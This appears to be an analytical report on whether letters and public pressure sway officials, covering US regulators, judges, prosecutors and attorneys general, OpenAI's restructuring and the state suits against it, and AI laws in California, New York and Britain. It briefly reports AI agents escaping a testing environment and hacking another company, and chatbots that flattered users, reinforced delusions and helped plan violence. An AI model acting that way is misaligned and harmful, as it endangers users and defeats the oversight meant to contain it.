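Some states elect the commissioners who regulate electricity prices, while in others the governor or legislature appoints them. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared prices from 1960 to 1997 in about 40 states that kept the same system throughout (summarised in Besley 2002, *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*). After adjusting for costs and other differences between states, they found that households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 a year less, in 1992 prices. Utilities in those states also passed on less of any change in their costs to customers.

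Besley and Coate argue that this happens because voters choose a governor on many issues, and few base their vote on electricity prices. A governor can therefore appoint regulators who favor the utilities without losing many votes. In an election for a utility commissioner, prices are the main issue.

The comparison covers nearly four decades, but its result depends on at most 11 states, the number that elected their commissioners in 1997. Those states may differ from the rest in ways that the adjustments miss. Earlier studies had mostly found little difference. States with elected regulators also had more power cuts, perhaps because low prices discouraged utilities from investing. Voters may have welcomed the low prices and noticed the less reliable supply only later.

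An attorney general's election falls between the two. The office handles crime, consumer fraud and lawsuits against the federal government, so a voter angry about a company may still choose a candidate based on abortion or immigration. By Besley and Coate's reasoning, attorneys general would respond less to consumers than elected utility commissioners do.

### Judges and prosecutors before elections

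Judges and prosecutors are a closer comparison in another way, because they apply the law to particular cases. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 Pennsylvania sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. Sitting judges there run unopposed in a yes-or-no vote every ten years, and their sentences grew longer as the vote approached. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time to this pattern, or an average of 30 to 45 days per case.

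They argue that judges respond to the public because voters know little about them. If most people have heard nothing about a judge, one publicised case can decide the election. Victims' families and police groups have a reason to publicise a sentence that seems too short, whereas an overly long one rarely makes the news. Judges therefore protect themselves by sentencing more harshly, even if their voters are moderate.

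The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, analysed ten states and confirmed the pattern in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, the three that earlier researchers had studied. They found no cycle in Georgia, Minnesota or Kentucky, and the data from Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee were inconclusive. The tenth state, Virginia, appoints its judges and showed no significant cycle. The best predictor of a cycle was how competitive judges' elections were.

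Prosecutors also seem to respond to elections. Okafor (2021), in *Prosecutor Politics*, collected career data on more than 4,200 district attorneys in about 40 states from roughly 1986 to 2006. District attorneys are the elected local prosecutors who decide whom to charge and what plea deals to offer. In election years, prison admissions per person rose enough to move a typical district attorney from the middle of the state's range to about the 80th percentile. Arrests and crime did not rise similarly, so the prosecutors' own decisions are the likely cause. The effect was larger in contested elections, and it shrank over the period as fewer Americans told pollsters that courts were too lenient.

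*Responsive justice?* (2014), a study of Colorado, comes closer to testing how officials respond to a message about one issue. It found that after a statewide vote on legalising marijuana, prosecutors changed how they handled drug cases in response to the result in their own district. But officials know that a referendum result measures local opinion much better than letters do.

All of this shows officials adjusting to voters in general. It doesn't show that they respond to the people who write to them.

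### An experiment with prosecutors' email

In *Do Elections Encourage Public Actors To Be More Responsive?*, McCannon and Williams (2022) tested only whether officials answered messages. They emailed 443 local prosecutors' offices in 2020, asking them to complete a short survey about staffing and budgets. Where the head prosecutor was running for re-election that year, 18.7% of offices responded, compared with about 12.3% elsewhere. The 6.4-point difference has a 95% interval from about zero to 13 points.

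When McCannon and Williams compared offices within the same state, the estimate rose to about 12 points and became statistically significant. That comparison can only use states where some prosecutors were running in 2020 and others weren't. Election years were also not assigned at random, so the two groups of offices may differ in other ways.

The survey emails came from university researchers, and a prosecutor might respond differently to a resident. To check, McCannon and Williams had graduate students send simple questions, such as where to get a copy of a police report, to 28 offices in their home counties. Fifteen offices answered the students, including all six that completed the survey. The survey therefore seems a reasonable guide to which offices answer the public, although the test was small.

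An office that answers more mail before an election won't necessarily investigate more companies, because answering an email takes a few minutes, while an investigation can take years and make a powerful enemy.

### What lobbyists can do

Companies have approached attorneys general more directly. *Lobbyists, Bearing Gifts, Pursue Attorneys General* (Lipton, 2014), a New York Times investigation, drew on more than 6,000 emails from over two dozen states. Its clearest example concerns the caffeinated drink 5-Hour Energy. More than 30 states were investigating whether the drink's advertising was deceptive. At a fundraising event in a California beach hotel in 2013, a lawyer for the drink's maker told Missouri's attorney general, Chris Koster, that his office was taking part in the investigation. Koster, who hadn't known this, phoned his office, and by the end of the weekend he had ordered his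 staff to withdraw.

This is unusually good evidence of influence, because Koster and the lawyer both confirmed the sequence, and without the conversation his staff would presumably have continued investigating, at least for a while. Koster said he withdrew because he didn't think the investigation had merit, and that he drank the product himself. That may be true, but someone with access to him had raised the question. A month after the event, he began requiring his top aides to approve any investigation of a publicly traded company or one with more than ten employees.

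The same law firm, Dickstein Shapiro, also lobbied Florida's attorney general, Pam Bondi. Her predecessor had sued online travel companies over hotel taxes. In 2011 a state legislator wrote urging her to pursue the case, estimating that Florida was losing $100 million a year. The firm, which represented two of the companies, contacted her deputy and argued against it. Her office dropped the case in 2013. A spokesman said the tax law was ambiguous. Florida judges had dismissed similar cases, so the office might have dropped this one without any lobbying. Bondi denied that access or donations affected her decisions.

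Bondi's office also declined to investigate the for-profit college Bridgepoint and the supplement company Herbalife after the firm arranged meetings. In both cases, the office said it had received few complaints. More complaints could have led to an investigation if that was the real reason, and would at least have removed the excuse if it wasn't. People who want an attorney general to act therefore have good reason to make sure that those with a personal grievance file complaints.

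In a memo pitching its services to a casino company, Dickstein listed what gets the attention of an attorney general's inner circle: news coverage, requests from advocacy groups, political benefit or harm, questions from legislators, and pitches from trusted lawyers. It didn't list individual letters. The firm was asking for $35,000 a month, so it had reason to stress the value of connections, but it also had long experience with these offices.

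An ambitious attorney general may also drop a case to please a donor, or sue a famous company to get on television. Lipton reports that the Republican Attorneys General Association raised $11.7 million in the first ten months of 2014, and that its Democratic counterpart had given Koster's campaigns at least $1.4 million. Many attorneys general hope to become governors or senators, and Horton (2025) describes a new era in which they use consumer lawsuits for personal and partisan gain. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) warns businesses that consumer cases are popular with constituents, and that 43 attorneys general are elected.

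Small offices can do more by working together. Stempson explains that in a multistate case, a few lead states do most of the work and the others join. A campaign that asks an attorney general to join an existing case is therefore making a much smaller request than one that asks for a new investigation.

### Chatbots, children and the states

Attorneys general began pressing AI companies over chatbots well before most of them sued. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies in a joint letter that they would hold the companies responsible for harming children. Reuters had just reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. In September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI and cited the suicide of a young Californian who had talked at length with ChatGPT. In December, dozens of attorneys general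 wrote again about chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their delusions.

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already widened an investigation of the company to cover possible crimes (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). The suit makes ten consumer protection claims and seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). In late September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction restricting the company (Perry, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

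On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would work with states on industry-wide policies.

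Bereaved families very likely helped bring this about. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself, had sued OpenAI about ten days before the September 2025 letter, and by October 2026 the company faced dozens of private suits. An attorney general can use the chat logs, witnesses and legal arguments from such suits. The suits also put individual deaths in the news, and Huber and Gordon think voters use this kind of coverage to judge officials they otherwise know nothing about. An election opponent can therefore easily attack an attorney general who ignores a widely reported death.

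But the California and Delaware letter proves only that the two attorneys general knew about the death and thought it worth citing. They might have written to OpenAI even if they hadn't known about it. The states that sued also had other reasons. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, which made a similar case against an AI company look more promising.

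Party may also have mattered. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October were Republicans, as was Uthmeier, whereas 42 attorneys general had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. The November election could explain why the eight sued in mid-October, three weeks before the vote, but not why these eight sued and others didn't. Six of the eight states were due to elect an attorney general that month, but so were about 30 of the 43 states that elect one, so eight of those 43 picked at random would typically include five or six that were voting.

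The number of complaints probably doesn't explain that either. California, Texas and New York weren't among the eight, though they have far more residents than Idaho or Montana and presumably more people with a grievance against ChatGPT. Complaints could still have mattered within a state by giving investigators a victim whose case they could prove.

Dated records from before each investigation began, such as a parent's complaint and a staff memo recommending action because of it, would help answer the question. Complaint totals published now wouldn't, because a well-publicised lawsuit prompts more people to complain. A reporter could request the complaints and memos under open records laws, which Lipton used to obtain the emails about lobbying, although states often withhold investigative files while a case is open.

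## Did public letters change OpenAI's restructuring?

Public letters may have helped change OpenAI's restructuring, but the main cause was probably that two attorneys general had the power to block it. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped a plan to free its business from its nonprofit parent's control, less than four weeks after a coalition of California groups asked the state's attorney general to stop it. By then, officials in Delaware and California had been questioning the company for months. The letter writers also wanted different things, and those who asked for a new, independent charity didn't get one.

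### A Delaware charity in California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and a cap limited investors' profits.

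In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with headquarters in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites a state law that lets California's attorney general supervise out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. Either attorney general could have sued to block the restructuring.

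The main events were:

- **January to September 2024.** Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote four letters to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, arguing that OpenAI no longer operated as a charity.
- **October 9, 2024.** Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
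- **April 9, 2025.** More than 50 California nonprofits, labor groups and foundations sent Bonta a 29-page *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).
- **Later in April 2025.** More than 30 people, including former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates, wrote to both attorneys general. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, obtained the 25-page letter. Its organisers call their campaign Not For Private Gain.
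- **May 5, 2025.** OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.
- **October 28, 2025.** Both attorneys general announced that they would not object to the revised plan, because OpenAI had accepted their conditions.

### What the letters asked for

In *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, a letter to both attorneys general, Public Citizen asked for a new charity to replace OpenAI's nonprofit and receive its assets. The nonprofit's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but pressure from investors and others soon brought him back. Public Citizen concluded that the business now controlled the charity.

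The California petition made a similar request and cited a precedent from the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies. California regulators required that the full value of the charitable assets go to independent foundations.

The former employees and their allies argued that no amount of money could compensate the public for losing control of a company that might build artificial general intelligence. They wanted the existing nonprofit to stay in charge, with a stronger board.

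| Issue | Public Citizen | California petition | Former employees and allies | What the attorneys general obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Dissolve the nonprofit | Halt the restructuring | Keep the nonprofit in control | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Safety primacy | A new charity to promote AI safety and access | Assets must serve the charitable mission | The mission must come before profit | Directors may consider only the mission, but only on safety and security issues |
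| Board independence | A separate organisation | A "genuinely independent" board | Replace directors if necessary | At least two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board |
| Payment for charitable assets | At least $30 billion | Full value | No price is enough | A stake of about 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Transfer to an independent charity | Yes | Yes | Not the main request | No |

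The former employees came closest to getting what they asked for. Public Citizen got the opposite of its main request, because OpenAI's nonprofit survived and received the shares. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had also asked both attorneys general to reject an earlier version of that arrangement, in which the proposed stake was worth $100 billion.

Most of the increase from the $30 billion Public Citizen asked for to the $130 billion payment came from OpenAI's growth, so the payment may be less of a success for the group than it looks. The $30 billion in Public Citizen's *As OpenAI Goes For-Profit* was 20% of a company then worth about $150 billion. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) implies a valuation of about $500 billion at the time of the deal.

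It is also hard to judge whether 26% was fair compensation, because the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above investors' caps. The table assumes the caps would have allowed investors and employees a total of $1 trillion, and it ignores the small share of profits the nonprofit could have received before investors reached their caps.

| OpenAI's total profits (invented figures) | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
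|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Almost nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Almost nothing | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

In this example, the caps would have been better for the nonprofit if profits exceeded about $1.35 trillion. The new arrangement is therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes a very successful but ordinary company, but worse if it transforms the economy, as its founders expected when they designed the caps. Delaware hired a financial adviser, Moelis, to analyse the transaction.

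### Was the May reversal smaller than it looked?

Many people saw OpenAI's May 5 announcement as a victory for public pressure, but critics soon argued that the company had kept most of its original plan. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* explains why. The company's old operating agreement put its duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the two, and the nonprofit's power to fire them doesn't change their legal duties while they serve.

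The public purpose would also be hard to enforce in court. Legal scholars had found no case in which a court held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its mission. Not For Private Gain found that five of the six safeguards it had identified were still at risk under the new plan, and that the sixth, the profit caps, would disappear. The finance chief of SoftBank, which had invested $30 billion, told investors that "nothing has really changed".

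The attorneys general won back some of this protection over the next five months. Under the final conditions, the company's charter must require directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair can't sit on the company's board. OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or a new mission for the company.

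Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Both judgements can be right. The result gives the public a nonprofit that can appoint and remove the directors, which OpenAI's first plan did not, but it removes the profit caps and the general duty to put the mission first that existed before 2024.

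### Did the letters cause the reversal?

The timing is consistent with the letters having influenced OpenAI, which changed its plan 26 days after the California petition and less than three weeks after the former employees sent their letter. OpenAI said it decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. The company thus gave the letter writers some of the credit, although "civic leaders" could include people who never wrote a letter. A company also has a reason to present a retreat as a response to the community.

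The petitioners' coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, describes itself in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) as one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation, which it says led to the reversal. The April petition can't have started that investigation, because Bonta's office had already asked OpenAI for information in late 2024, according to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat, and The Markup (2025) reported on the inquiry in January. But coalition members may have contacted the office earlier, and the petition may have made the investigation more urgent.

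The evidence that Public Citizen influenced California is stronger. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025), Bonta described an investigation lasting "the last year and a half". That would put its start around April 2024, soon after Public Citizen's first two letters and several months before Reuters reported the restructuring plan. But Bonta said he had been investigating that plan, which was not public in April 2024, so he may have rounded up from about a year.

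Public Citizen almost certainly didn't prompt Delaware's review. Its own records show that its first four letters all went to California, and its letter to both officials seems to date from December 2024, two months after Jennings began the review. She told OpenAI she was writing because of reports about the conversion, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024).

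OpenAI took the petition seriously enough to answer it, but conceded nothing to the petitioners in its reply. Ten days after the reversal, its lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page letter. OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was complying with the law and said that many of the petition's arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". It also criticised the petitioners for saying that it planned to remove the nonprofit's control, a plan it had just abandoned.

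The best evidence that a letter writer influenced the details comes after May 5. In response to the new plan, Not For Private Gain suggested that the company's charter guarantee that the mission would come before profit. The October conditions include this guarantee only for safety and security. The attorneys general may have taken the idea from the group, but it is an obvious remedy and their own lawyers may have thought of it.

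### Did the attorneys general force OpenAI's hand?

According to Delaware's account, OpenAI changed its plan "after engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings is an elected official describing her own success, so her account is not neutral, but the timing supports it. Her review began almost seven months before the reversal, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Regulator Talks to Become For-Profit Company* (2024) reported that OpenAI was in early talks with Bonta's office by November 2024.

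The officials could also take OpenAI to court on the public's behalf, which the letter writers could not do. Lawyers for both states argued that the public mission had to survive the restructuring, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A plan that removed the nonprofit's control would have been hard to reconcile with that position, even without a petition.

Some conditions reflect the officials' own priorities. OpenAI promised Bonta that it would keep its headquarters in California, and the agreement discusses jobs and tax revenue at length. None of the three groups had made this a main request.

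But the letters may have affected how hard the officials pressed OpenAI. Axios noted that Delaware has a reputation for regulating companies and nonprofits lightly. Jennings could have asked a few questions and approved the first plan. The April letters showed both officials, who are elected Democrats, that Nobel laureates, labor groups and former employees would object if they approved it. In Judge-Lord's terms, this was political information. The letters also contained legal arguments that the officials could use.

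It also came from people who didn't compete with OpenAI. Meta had urged Bonta to stop the conversion in December 2024, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival AI company, had asked permission to sue in California's name. Bonta's office refused Musk in April, noting his personal and financial interests. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the Nobel laureates, said he was glad of an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk".

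### Musk's lawsuit and the investors' deadlines

Musk had sued OpenAI in August 2024, arguing that it was abandoning its charitable purpose. He also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. His lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason to choose a plan that was easier to defend in court, and keeping the nonprofit in control weakened his argument. OpenAI's lawyers clearly had him in mind when they replied to the California petition, since their reply mentions him nearly twenty times even though the petition came from local nonprofits and unions.

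That doesn't prove Musk caused the reversal, because OpenAI had a tactical reason to associate its critics with an unpopular competitor. The concession also didn't end the lawsuit. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), his lawyer promised to continue and accused the attorneys general of trying to "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal".

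The lawsuit also overlapped with the official reviews. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reports that Delaware disclosed its investigation in a brief to the court hearing Musk's case. But Jennings had opened her review more than two months earlier, and Delaware's account of the reversal doesn't mention Musk.

Investors had wanted less nonprofit control, so they probably didn't ask for the reversal. But their deadlines probably gave the attorneys general more power over OpenAI. Between October 2024 and April 2025, the company raised more than $46 billion. According to Obsolete, investors could ask for most of it back if OpenAI missed certain restructuring deadlines, the earliest at the end of 2025. SoftBank alone could reclaim $10 billion. A state lawsuit could have lasted well past those deadlines, even if OpenAI had eventually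 won.

So OpenAI had a strong reason to find a plan that the attorneys general would accept and investors could tolerate. SoftBank's relaxed reaction suggests that investors could tolerate the May plan. This incentive could explain the reversal even without the letters, but it doesn't show how much the officials demanded. Drafts and correspondence from early 2025 would help to separate the causes. If OpenAI had already offered to keep the nonprofit in control before April 9, neither of the April letters could have caused that decision. If the officials had been ready to accept the first plan until the letters arrived, the letters would deserve most of the credit.

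### Musk's trial and later requests

Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge decided the main legal question, whether OpenAI had breached its duties as a charity, so the attorneys general's agreements remain the main official check on the restructuring.

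Both sides had kept writing to the two offices. In April 2026, OpenAI asked Bonta and Jennings to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). In May, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit his agreement in light of evidence from the trial. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and a review of whether the nonprofit's board is independent enough. Bonta does not appear to have reopened the agreement.

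### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026.

| Assessment | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that the group had found no public evidence of a breach, and some relevant documents were not public. For example, OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval rights. The group did have little reason to be generous to OpenAI, though, because it opposed the restructuring.

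The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for information had delayed others. This is some evidence that the committee has influence in practice. It doesn't show that the attorneys general's conditions caused the delays, because the committee already had authority over safety before the deal, and Not For Private Gain could not establish when the delays happened.

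OpenAI met one outstanding condition on September 9, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Two of the 11 directors then sat only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics who had also written to Bonta that May, calls this the "bare minimum". The nonprofit's control depends on its directors, most of whom also sit on the company board they are supposed to supervise.

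The most serious test of the conditions came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain asked whether OpenAI had put safety ahead of commercial interests, as its charter now requires, and whether the Safety and Security Committee had known about earlier warning signs, but nobody outside the company seems to know the answers.

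In September, Bonta opened a formal investigation and demanded documents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16, he sued both the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

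The restructuring agreement promised Bonta's office quarterly meetings with senior staff and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. Yet the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of obstructing his investigation and answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the agreement did not give him the access he needed. He brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could have used without the agreement.

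## Has public input changed AI laws and rules?

Public opposition has probably helped stop some AI proposals, including a ban on state AI laws in the United States and a British plan to let developers train AI on copyrighted work. It has done less to protect strict AI safety bills, which California and New York both weakened after industry objected. The winning side always had powerful allies as well as letters, so it is hard to tell how much the letters contributed.

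### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and as supported by White House advisers. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

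The opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. On June 30, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's political show, *War Room*, and urged viewers to call their senators. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reports that Davis later claimed 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. That would be about 90 per senator if spread evenly. Matching the rate in Michigan's smallest treatment group would take around 2,200 per senator in an average state. But the calls came within a day, from viewers whom Republican senators might fear losing.

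The opposition was less decisive than the 99–1 vote suggests. Opponents needed 51 votes, and days earlier The Texas Tribune (2025) had reported that most of the 47 Democrats seemed to be on their side. Two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, had already come out against the moratorium. A third, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, had agreed to a compromise that shortened it to five years and exempted some state laws, but on the evening of June 30 she abandoned the deal and proposed removing the whole provision. If every Democrat agreed, that made 50 votes, and Susan Collins of Maine made 51. Removal would probably have passed without the other 48 Republicans who voted for it.

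So the calls most likely changed the outcome only if they moved Blackburn or Collins, or stopped the president from rescuing the moratorium. Blackburn changed her position on the day of the calls, but several other things could explain that:

- **Her earlier views.** She had opposed the moratorium before she negotiated the compromise. On June 18, she had joined a roundtable against it with the attorney general of her own state, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.
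- **State officials.** Blackburn, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, cites the opposition of attorneys general and Republican governors.
- **Criticism of the deal.** The Democratic senator Maria Cantwell said the compromise did "nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.
- **Private lobbying.** Bannon told Nguyen that he had phoned Blackburn and promised his audience's support if she backed out. Her spokeswoman disputed that he had persuaded her.

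Davis also lobbied the White House. He told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral (AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025)). Supporters of the moratorium expected Trump to issue a statement that night, which would have made it easier for Republicans to vote with them, but he never did. Davis ran his public and private campaigns at the same time, and nothing on record separates their effects.

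Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the result. That overstates their role, since opponents already had two of the four Republican votes they needed. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) credits a much broader coalition that included labor unions, religious organisations and more than 100 consumer and children's groups. The calls may well have tipped the vote, but only because others had already made it close.

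The victory was also temporary. By November 2025, Republicans were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a three-year version as part of a wider AI bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the midterms, a weak one on electricity costs.

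### California's second attempt

California lawmakers passed SB 1047 in 2024 to regulate the most powerful AI models. An early version would have required developers to determine before release that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. Technology groups and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed the bill (Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*). A total of 165 companies and organisations registered opposition (San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

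Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. They published a draft report in March 2025 and received more than 100 public comments (Farella Braun + Martel, *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*). According to the press release for the final report, the experts incorporated this feedback (Governor of California, 2025), but finding out whether the comments changed any recommendations would require comparing the two versions.

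State senator Scott Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the final report. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, including Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI. Legislators then cut back the bill in August and September 2025. The table combines changes described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) and the San Francisco Public Press.

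| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Annual revenue above which the strictest duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Developer must report it | Developer must report it only if it causes death or injury |
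| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make an incident catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

All but the last change favored industry. The committee's analysis says legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This is better evidence of influence than most agencies provide, because it gives a reason for changes that went the way opponents wanted.

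It is less clear whose objections mattered. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer. The best rival explanation is that, after the previous year's veto, Wiener needed a bill Newsom would sign. He might therefore have cut it even if no company had written to him. But industry opposition may also have contributed to that veto.

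Whether supporters succeeded depends on what one assumes would have happened without them. They lost parts of the July draft, including the audits, which the experts had also recommended. But California had no such law before SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The sponsors probably deserve some credit, because they promoted the bill from inside the process. There is much less evidence about the effect of letters from the wider public. A survey by TechEquity, an advocacy group, found that 70% of Californians supported strong AI laws, but that didn't prevent the cuts.

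### New York's rewritten RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wrote to lawmakers that month calling the bill "unworkable". Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, spent three months campaigning to weaken the bill. Its methods included a donation to Governor Kathy Hochul's re-election campaign and an astroturf campaign, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

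In December, Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with text almost identical to SB 53 (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025)). The next day, more than 150 parents sent her a letter, organised by the advocacy groups The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether, asking her to sign the bill without changes. She signed it a week later, after legislators had agreed to pass a rewrite the following year.

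The legislators did win some changes to her proposal, which City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes:

| Issue | Legislature's bill | Hochul's proposal | Final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When a developer must report | Also if it believes a threat is imminent | Only after a definite incident | Also if it reasonably believes one has occurred |
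| How the law decides which companies it covers | Computing cost | Revenue | Revenue |
| Releasing an unsafe model | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The parents' letter can't have influenced Hochul's first offer, because she made it before the letter. The letter could have strengthened the legislators' position in the last week of negotiations, but the concessions they won have a simpler explanation. Hochul needed the legislature to pass her amendments, and the bill's sponsors had refused to accept such a weak version, which they could have done without the letter.

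Industry pressure is a plausible reason for the rewrite, but Hochul may instead have wanted both states to have similar rules, and SB 53 gave her text that another Democratic governor had already accepted. The donation doesn't show that she would have signed the original bill without it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 also reduced penalties and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

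### Template letters about copyright in Britain

The British government provides the clearest case of officials changing position after a consultation on AI. In December 2024, it published four options for copyright and AI training and said it preferred to let developers train AI on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The consultation received 11,520 responses in ten weeks. Most came from the creative industries, and many repeated or adapted template letters. Officials read every response individually, according to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

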